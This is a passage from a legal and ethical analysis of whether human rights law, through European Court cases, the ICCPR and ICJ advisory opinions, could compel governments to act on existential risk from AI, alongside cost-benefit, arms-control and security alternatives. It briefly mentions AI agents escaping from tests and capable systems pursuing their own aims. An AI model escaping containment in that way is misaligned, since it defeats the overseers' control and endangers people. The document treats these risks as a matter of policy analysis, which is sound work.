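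The association, which had more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73, succeeded. The judges held that an association can bring a climate case if it is lawfully established or entitled to act in the country, has the defence of human rights against climate change among its purposes, and is qualified to represent the people affected. It does not have to show that any of its members would count as a victim. The judges reasoned that climate cases are complex and expensive, that the harm may be irreversible, and that future generations have little political influence. They also noted that no Swiss court had properly heard the women's case.

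Verfassungsblog (2026) points to signs in Greenpeace Nordic, the Norwegian oil case, that the Court applies these conditions flexibly. An association concerned with AI could probably meet equivalent conditions by writing suitable statutes and recruiting members, but it would first have to persuade the Court to apply them outside climate cases.

The prospects are poor. In Cannavacciuolo, the European Court of Human Rights (2025) rejected the applications of five local associations by six votes to one. It said that the rule in KlimaSeniorinnen applied only to climate change, and that the associations' members could have applied in their own names, as other residents had. *Victim or not* (Dabrowska, 2025) reports that one of the judges, Frédéric Krenc, found it hard to justify limiting the rule to climate change, because widespread pollution can also be urgent, severe and irreversible.

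His objection is even stronger for AI, because extinction would be irreversible and individuals would almost certainly fail the test. If associations could not apply either, nobody could. But the Court might take this as a reason to leave the question to parliaments. It would also have no AI equivalent of the Aarhus Convention, which it drew on in KlimaSeniorinnen. That treaty gives environmental organisations access to courts, and nearly all Council of Europe states have ratified it. Strasbourg Observers points out that the judges thought climate change differed even from the problems that treaty was meant for. A larger panel of the Court might one day extend the rule to AI, but an association that applied now would probably lose.

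### A claim against the United Kingdom

Suppose 3,000 people in Britain form an association to defend their right to life against dangerous AI. In January 2027 it asks the government to require independent testing of frontier models, secure containment of AI agents and prompt reports of accidents. It also wants hospitals and water companies to be able to work without AI. The government refuses, saying that voluntary testing works.

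The association must first try the British courts. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, it can bring a claim only if it would count as a victim in Strasbourg. A failure to propose legislation to Parliament is not an unlawful act under the Act, so the association would have to complain that ministers had not used powers they already have. In 2021 the High Court refused to let a similar climate case, brought by the group Plan B Earth, go to a full hearing. Losing could also be expensive, because the £10,000 limit on what a losing organisation normally pays towards its opponent's costs in environmental cases would not cover a case about AI.

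After losing at home, the association applies to the Court in Strasbourg. It should rely on the right to private life as well as the right to life, because in KlimaSeniorinnen the judges doubted whether the right to life applied and decided the case under private life alone. The government's best objection is that AI has not harmed any of the members. The association would probably overcome this objection, since the Court accepts complaints from uninjured people whose lives a dangerous activity puts at risk.

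The government's best answer on the evidence is that experts disagree about extinction. The association should therefore begin its case with the risk of attacks on hospitals, for which it could cite the government's own tests of GPT-6 Astra and the prime minister's warning. That evidence might be enough for patients of a hospital with known weaknesses.

The argument about the state's duty would be more evenly balanced. Britain would defend its voluntary testing, and it has a slight advantage as long as the companies cooperate. If a major developer had refused the AI Security Institute access, the Court might well find a violation.

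Causation should be easier to establish. The association need only show that the measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm. The government would argue that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a hospital that can work without its computers is better protected wherever an attack comes from.

The claim would most likely fail on standing, because the association does not work on climate change and cannot itself be killed. Its lawyers should therefore add individual applicants, such as a dialysis patient whose hospital appears on an official list of vulnerable sites. Her position would resemble that of the residents who won in Cannavacciuolo. However, the government could then answer her complaint by securing her hospital and leave frontier models unregulated.

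A successful claim would bring only a limited remedy. In KlimaSeniorinnen the Court found that Switzerland needed new legislation, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Watch this space take 2* explains that the Court took a declaratory approach and left Switzerland to choose the measures. The Court awarded the association €80,000 for costs. A British association could similarly expect the Court to find the rules inadequate without ordering the UK to adopt any particular law.

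The association would also have to wait years for a judgment. The KlimaSeniorinnen application was made on 26 November 2020, according to the International Commission of Jurists, so the judgment took nearly three and a half years. TRT World's *Europe's top court condemns Switzerland in landmark climate ruling* notes that the Court had treated the case as a priority. If the British courts took two years and the European Court then took as long as it did in KlimaSeniorinnen, the association would have its judgment in mid-2032. The Court can order emergency measures while a case is pending, but mainly does so to stop deportations.

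### The same claim against the United States

An American association would get little help from its own courts. In DeShaney v Winnebago County (1989), where social workers had failed to protect a boy from his violent father, the Supreme Court held that the constitution generally does not oblige the state to protect people from private violence. In the climate case Juliana v United States, an appeals court held in 2020 that 21 young people could not sue because judges had no power to order the national plan the plaintiffs wanted.

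The association could then petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which lets organisations complain on behalf of others. This makes standing much easier to establish than in Strasbourg, although the petition would still need to concern identifiable victims. A similar attempt failed in 2006, when the Commission declined to process a petition from Inuit who blamed the United States for global warming. The Commission might be more receptive now that the Inter-American Court has developed the law on environmental harm, but the Commission could still only make recommendations.

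Another argument relies on Article 6 of the ICCPR. In 2023 the White House's updated plan for AI research listed "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among the long-term risks. The argument is that a danger the government has acknowledged is reasonably foreseeable, so the government must take adequate preventive measures, such as licensing and supervising AI developers. Another state, though not an individual, could take this complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee, because the United States accepted the procedure for complaints between states when it ratified the ICCPR.

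The White House document shows that the government knew people were worried, but not that the danger is real or how likely it is. Governments often fund research into risks that turn out to be small. A more ambitious version of the argument mistakes public attention for evidence by holding that the danger became "real" in the legal sense when ChatGPT appeared, because ordinary people could then imagine it. The tests on GPT-6 Astra and the Hugging Face incident would support the argument much better than the 2023 document does. The proposed measures are reasonable, but they come mainly from Strasbourg judgments, which do not bind the United States.

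The procedure is the complaint's greatest weakness. Only the roughly fifty states that have accepted the procedure under Article 41 of the ICCPR can complain. The two governments have six months to settle the matter before either can take it to the Human Rights Committee, which then tries to help them agree. If they do not, the Committee can report only the facts and the two sides' arguments. It cannot rule, even in a non-binding way, that the United States broke Article 6. No state is known to have used the procedure.

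Advocates of such a complaint hope the embarrassment would lead to action, and it might. An organisation could cause similar embarrassment more easily by sending evidence to the Committee before its next review of the United States, where the Committee can at least say what it thinks.

### The same claim against China

China is not a party to the ICCPR, so this argument cannot be made against it. It is a party to the treaties on economic and social rights and on children's rights, but accepts no individual complaints under either. The committees that monitor those two treaties could ask about AI when they examine China's periodic reports, and other governments could raise it in the Human Rights Council's peer review.

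Chinese prosecutors can bring public-interest cases about pollution and the misuse of personal data. They might one day bring similar cases about unsafe AI, but they answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to challenge national AI policy. An independent association is also a less realistic claimant in China, because such organisations generally need official approval to exist.

A foreign government could not easily sue the United States or China at the International Court of Justice. The court hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither country accepts it in general.

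### Asking for an advisory opinion

An advisory opinion avoids most of these obstacles because it requires no victim and no state has to agree to be sued. The campaign for the 2025 climate opinion began in 2019, when 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific asked the leaders of Pacific states to take the issue of climate change to the International Court of Justice. Vanuatu, an island state of about 300,000 people, took up the idea in 2021 and formed a group of 18 countries to draft the request.

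On 29 March 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted the request without a vote, as resolution 77/276. More than 130 states had sponsored it. The Assembly asked what international law requires states to do to protect the climate for present and future generations, and what the legal consequences are for states that have caused significant harm. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

No government is known to have proposed a similar request about AI. Such a request would need a sponsor willing to antagonize the United States and China, and more votes for than against in the General Assembly, where abstentions do not count. It could pass despite opposition from powerful states. In 1994 the General Assembly requested the opinion on nuclear weapons by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, although the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against.

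The request should come from the General Assembly. The World Health Organization asked its own question about nuclear weapons in 1993, and the judges refused to answer because the legality of using such weapons was outside the organization's responsibilities. A specialised agency such as the International Telecommunication Union might face the same objection if it asked about AI.

The wording of the question would also matter. If the General Assembly asked whether AI threatens humanity with extinction, it would be asking the judges to settle a scientific dispute. They could more easily say what states must do about serious AI risks whose probability is uncertain. In the climate case they had several treaties and science that states accepted, but on AI they might say only that states must exercise due diligence. That would be useful against a government that denied having any duty, but it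 would not tell the government what to do.

An advisory opinion could also leave claimants in other courts worse off, if the judges held that the law does not yet cover speculative dangers from AI. Nuclear-armed states have benefited since 1996 from the International Court of Justice's failure to decide whether nuclear weapons could lawfully be used in extreme self-defence. If the General Assembly asked for an opinion on AI in September 2027 and the judges took as long as they did over climate change, they would deliver it in January 2030.

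### What happened after KlimaSeniorinnen

Switzerland has a mixed record so far before the Committee of Ministers, the body of governments that supervises compliance with Strasbourg judgments. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, Switzerland paid the €80,000 on time and regularly reported to the Committee. But in August 2024 its government said that Swiss climate policy already met the judgment's requirements and rejected the wider standing for associations. The main laws the government relied on were already under way before the judgment.

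Switzerland asked the Committee to close the case, but the Committee refused in March 2025. One of the association's lawyers called the decision a "stinging rebuke", according to Swissinfo. The Committee was more accommodating in September, when, according to the Council of Europe, it noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice" and invited the government to consider creating an independent body to monitor climate policy. Grantham Research Institute's *Submission to the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe* (2026) responds to that invitation. Greenpeace and another campaign group had sent the Committee an earlier version in June.

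The Swiss newspaper Blick wrote in June 2026 that the judgment's effects were hardly visible any more. Its article *Bekommt die Schweiz Klima-Kontrolleure?* quotes Mike Egger, a member of parliament from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, who dismissed the proposed body as a "self-help group" for the left-green climate alliance. In December the Committee again refused to close the case. Boursorama's *La Suisse à nouveau épinglée pour inaction climatique* reports that the Committee saw "certain risks" that Switzerland would not fully meet its 2030 emissions targets. The Committee will return to the case by December 2027.

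A judgment can keep a government answering questions for years, but it may not change policy much if the government believes it has already done enough. On AI, Britain could probably satisfy the Committee by giving its Institute legal powers and publishing regular reports. Without an equivalent of an emissions target, the Committee would find it harder to tell whether these steps had made frontier models safer.

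### What happened after Cannavacciuolo

The Court was more specific with Italy. It used its pilot judgment procedure, which is for problems that affect many people. ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) notes that this was the procedure's first use in an environmental case. Italy has two years from the date the judgment became final to produce the clean-up strategy and the other measures. That deadline is unlikely to fall before the end of April 2027, so it is too early to say that Italy has missed it. Bernasconi's *Giustizia ambientale, diritto alla vita e responsabilità dello Stato* (2025) already criticises the Italian government's "persistent inertia".

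Earlier cases give little reason for optimism. In 2019 the Court held Italy responsible for pollution from a steelworks in Taranto, and supervision of that judgment was still under way in 2025, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *In the land of fires Italy has violated the right to life*.

In Di Sarno v Italy (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation over uncollected rubbish around Naples. The authorities had removed only 1.9% of the old waste stored in the region by February 2018, and nearly 20% by 2021. Progress was slow even though the EU's Court of Justice had imposed stronger penalties in 2015, ordering Italy to pay €20 million plus €120,000 for every day it failed to fix the region's waste system.

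Moving millions of tonnes of rubbish is slow even for a willing government. Such a government could comply with a judgment on AI much faster, because giving a regulator the power to inspect AI models would take only a short statute. A government that did not want to comply could probably delay for as long as Italy has, and frontier models would change many times before the Committee closed the case.

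## Whether human rights are a sound basis for acting on existential risk

Governments do not need human rights law to act on existential risk from AI. They could act because the benefits exceed the costs, because rival states have agreed to do the same, or because their own security is at stake. These alternatives are worth considering because courts can be as slow as those in the Italian waste cases.

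One clear advantage of human rights law is that governments have already agreed to it. Every UN member state has ratified at least one of the main UN human rights treaties, while a new treaty on AI would take years to negotiate. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that binding international rules on AI would have to specify which values they protect, and that the usual phrase "human values" hides how much people disagree. Governments disagree about rights too, but hardly any openly claim that they may leave their people to die.

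The right to life is also a suitable basis because a state owes protection to each person, so it cannot simply weigh one person's death against another's profits. Cost still matters, but the government owes the people exposed to the danger a justification for it. Committees and courts can ask for that justification, and even China has to answer questions from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child.

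But the agreement is about the right to life in general, and many of the governments that ratified the treaties would deny having agreed to anything about AI.

### Whether exposing people to a risk wrongs them

A training run with a small chance of killing everyone will probably kill nobody, and if no harm occurs, it is not obvious whose rights the developer has violated. Someone who poisons a river, by contrast, wrongs the people who drink from it.

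The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for this. Physicists had considered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts that three of them studied the danger and thought it very unlikely, though they still called further work "highly desirable" in their 1946 report. Scientists now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere. Whether the people in charge of the test still wronged everyone alive in 1945 depends on whether people have a right not to be put at risk by others.

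The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm is enough to violate a right, as the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* explains. If any probability is enough, ordinary life becomes impossible, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man who, by making toast, exposes his neighbour to a chance of perhaps one in billions of dying in a fire.

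McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that people have a right against even tiny risks. If that right were absolute, it would forbid almost every action, but he denies that rights are absolute. For example, he thinks someone who suddenly needs a little of an absent neighbour's drug to save his life may take it, but must compensate her later. In general, he thinks one may infringe a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on its holder. For a risk, he measures the burden by multiplying the harm by its probability. A Sunday drive burdens the people near the road so little that pleasure is enough to justify it. Speeding needs a more serious reason, such as getting a badly injured person to hospital. In normal circumstances, no benefit would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

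An alternative is to recognise a right only against risks above some threshold. McCarthy objects with the case of a man who wants to dispose of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a 1 in a million risk. If the threshold lies between these two risks, only dumping it in the pond violates anyone's rights, although pouring it into the river would kill 100,000 times as many people on average.

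Extinction kills everyone together, so a 1% chance of it exposes each person to a 1% risk of death. That is a thousand times the neighbour's risk from the pond, and it would count as high on any threshold that McCarthy or Smith uses as an example. People sometimes mistakenly describe extinction as a risk like the river's, a small chance spread over everyone. The river dilutes the chemical, so each person downstream faces less danger than the neighbour by the pond.

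The choice between the two views therefore matters mainly at much lower probabilities. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, a threshold would probably exclude the risk. On McCarthy's view, the developer would still infringe the rights of 8 billion people and would need a substantial benefit to justify it, though a useful new medicine might be enough.

A threshold also has to apply to the combined risk from all AI models, even if a government approves them one at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI in return for its benefits, including protection from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% by the 35th release.

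Smith thinks McCarthy makes rights too weak, because a right has little value if someone's wish for toast can override it. He proposes measuring risk by how much explanation the harm would need. Suppose a man picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a woman's head. Her death is very improbable, but it would need no special explanation, since the bullet had to be in one of the guns. A fatal fire caused by making toast would need one, such as faulty wiring and a cook who had fallen asleep. On Smith's account, people have a right against risks of harm that would need no special explanation, however improbable the harm.

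Smith's test is attractive for AI because people can apply it without agreeing on a probability, but they would still disagree about the answer. Researchers who expect very capable systems to pursue their own aims by default would say that losing control of one needs no special explanation. Sceptics would say that extinction, like the fire, would take a long chain of unusual failures. The Hugging Face incident supports the researchers only on the early steps.

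Consent does not easily solve the problem either. A patient can agree to a risky experiment, but if each of 8 billion people had a veto over a technology, nobody could build anything. Häggström accepts this but argues that AI companies still need democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In 2025 he thought neither condition was met. Even an election in the United States that met both would not give the consent of people in other countries, such as Kenya.

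Others doubt that the paralysis problem has a solution. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), considers a risk threshold and a duty to compensate people for every infringement, and finds serious practical difficulties with each. He concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold should be. Compensation would also be useless after extinction, since no one would be left to receive it.

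Human rights law partly avoids the problem that a general right against risk would rule out everyday activities such as making toast, because it recognises no such right and requires states only to take reasonable care over serious dangers. In Cannavacciuolo, the court did not require proof that the waste had made anyone ill, so the objection that rights do not concern mere risk also fails as a matter of law. Holm's demand for a threshold is harder to meet, because the courts have defined it only vaguely.

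### Speculative dangers and present harms

Many people who work on human rights have the more practical worry that concern about extinction will crowd out concern about harm that AI is already doing. Jecker (2024), a bioethicist, argues that existential risk grabs headlines and diverts attention from more immediate problems. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, part of a symposium on AI and human rights, criticizes the debate for moving away from "real-world harm" and mirroring the technology industry's own narrative. People have already been refused benefits because of faulty algorithms or been misidentified by cameras, and some of them have lawyers and evidence.

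The best available test suggests that the public can worry about both existential risk and the immediate harms of AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in 2025 with about 10,800 participants. Reading headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which already worried them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about regulators, who must divide a fixed number of staff between the two.

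Some prominent figures now treat catastrophic risks and present harms as compatible concerns. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a statement from a group of former political leaders and several AI experts, warns of potentially catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks alongside mass surveillance and discrimination. Its signatories include Stuart Russell, best known in this debate for his work on losing control of AI, and Kate Crawford, best known for her work on its present social harms.

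Reducing disinformation and surveillance now might also make an existential catastrophe less likely, if such a catastrophe can build up gradually. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden, decisive takeover by AI with an accumulative route, in which many smaller, connected disruptions push society past critical thresholds. The link is plausible for the gradual loss of political control, but an audit for racial bias would do almost nothing to contain a group of AI agents that had escaped from a test. Powers to inspect models and investigate accidents would help with both human rights and existential risk, so a regulator short of money should probably start there.

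Human rights lawyers also fear "rights inflation", in which each new right reduces the value of the others. Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of general comment 36, discusses this in a white paper for the University of Oxford, *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025). He adds that some lawyers are afraid to ask for new rights because they would be admitting that the existing ones have gaps, which would make those harder to rely on in the meantime.

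Neither fear is a strong objection to a claim based on the right to life, which has been in the treaties from the start. The greater danger is that judges might accept a frightening scenario in place of evidence, whether from a claimant or from a government defending mass surveillance.

It is also doubtful that recognising more rights always weakens the old ones. The UN General Assembly recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in 2022, and this does not seem to have weakened the ban on torture. McCarthy suspects that rights lose value when people multiply them and also treat each one as absolute. If so, a modest duty to test frontier models would weaken the right to life less than an absolute claim to safety from every conceivable AI.

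### Slow institutions built for states

Shany also criticizes human rights institutions. He says the strong expectations that they would help to steer AI policy and hold technology companies to account remain "largely unmet". No detailed and widely supported plan for applying human rights to AI has emerged. Most of the international texts are either very general or very technical, and the technical ones seldom mention rights.

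He blames the law's focus on states rather than companies and its heavy reliance on complaints from individual victims, who may not know that an AI system has harmed them. He considers this method "largely ineffective" for AI, and it is even less suited to addressing the risk of extinction.

Shany proposes an international AI bill of human rights, developed at first through non-binding texts. It would cover access to AI, data protection, bias, transparency, manipulation, human decision-making and accountability. It would not cover catastrophic risk, although he discusses accidents and hacking elsewhere in the paper. Even this bill would be hard to achieve. The drafters of the Council of Europe's AI convention considered a detailed list of rights, but some people involved in the negotiations told him that agreeing on one had not been politically feasible.

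The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu made a more radical criticism in 2021. He thinks familiar problems, such as discrimination, are the easiest because human rights lawyers already recognise them. He worries more about harms that nobody has yet identified or described in legal terms, and he believes that some convincing ways of understanding AI leave no room for a human rights response. He wants to break what he calls the "monopoly" of human rights on addressing harm and suffering, so that society has more safeguards against failure.

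Liu's description fits the gradual loss of political control well, but his claim of a monopoly is exaggerated. The EU's AI rules, the most detailed in force, are mainly product regulation. In *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), the Institute for Human Rights and Business complained of nearly the opposite, that the human rights framework had "not featured prominently" in what governments and companies were doing about AI.

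Liu's argument for more barriers supports keeping human rights law but not relying on it alone. One of his models is accident prevention, where several imperfect safeguards can together stop a disaster that any one of them would miss. The law's focus on states is also less of a defect than it seems, because only a government can force a developer to admit inspectors. The more serious weakness is that people have little recourse against the American and Chinese governments.

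### Other grounds for action

Cost-benefit analysis can help decide how much safety is enough, which human rights law leaves vague. American transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save, on average, 34,000 of the 340 million people in the United States, so it would be worth about $440 billion to that country alone. A finance ministry will find this figure easier to use than a judgment requiring "reasonable" care.

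The method's moral drawback, however, is that it adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a large enough benefit to some people can justify any loss to others. *Risk Ethics* criticises utilitarian reasoning generally for this. The profits from a new model could in principle outweigh the deaths of people who never used it. Human rights law also compares interests, but it gives the person at risk a claim of her own, which the government must answer even if most people would gain.

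Arms-control treaties can assure states about what their rivals are doing. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. A similar agreement on AI could let inspectors check large data centres, so that neither the United States nor China had to trust the other's promises. Human rights treaties offer no such reciprocal assurance, because each state owes its duties whatever the others do.

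An arms-control treaty lasts only as long as both sides want it to. New START let either party withdraw on three months' notice. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The ICCPR has no withdrawal clause, and it protects people even when their government is on bad terms with every potential treaty partner. Arms-control treaties also give those people no right to file a complaint.

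Governments usually act fastest on national security. The American controls on chip exports, for example, needed no new statute or treaty. Security agencies have money, engineers and access to secrets, while the members of the UN Human Rights Committee work part-time. The agencies are therefore better placed to find out within a week what an escaped AI system is doing.

National security arguments are less reliable on whether to build the system at all. A government that thinks its rival will soon have a dangerous technology may decide to get it first, so the same concern for security can justify both containment and a race. The Elders reject the idea that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. National security also gives a government little reason to care about deaths abroad, and officials can keep their reasoning secret. Human rights law requires governments to justify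 intrusive measures publicly, and on some readings it also protects people abroad.

### A voluntary pause

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI, but, as Druzin and colleagues note, there was no pause. Suppose the leading American developers now agreed to one without any law requiring it.

A cost-benefit analyst would compare the lives lost because of the pause with the lives it could be expected to save. Suppose the pause delayed medical advances that would have saved 100,000 lives. If it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives on average and be well worth it. If it lowered the chance by only 1 in 100,000, it would save 80,000 on average and do more harm than good. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so the analyst could defend either answer.

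An arms-control negotiator would ask whether Chinese developers had stopped too. If they had not, she would regard the pause as a unilateral concession by the United States, though it might be useful as an opening offer. A national security official might object for the same reason, but he might change his mind if he thought the models could attack American networks or Chinese spies were about to steal them. He might also want the military's own projects to continue.

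On McCarthy's theory, developers owe it to everyone to stop if the benefits of the next model do not sufficiently outweigh the danger, because they are the ones imposing the risk. Human rights treaties, by contrast, would allow the companies to pause but would not oblige them to. On present evidence, the treaties probably would not oblige the government to order a pause either.

The treaties would still apply to the government while the companies waited. Competition authorities might treat an agreement between rivals to delay their products as an illegal cartel, so a government with a duty to protect life would have good reason to look for a lawful exemption. It would also need to use the six months to test the existing models, decide what evidence should allow training to resume, and give a regulator the power to check that evidence. If the companies resumed training before the government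 had done any of this, it could no longer claim that it had lacked time.
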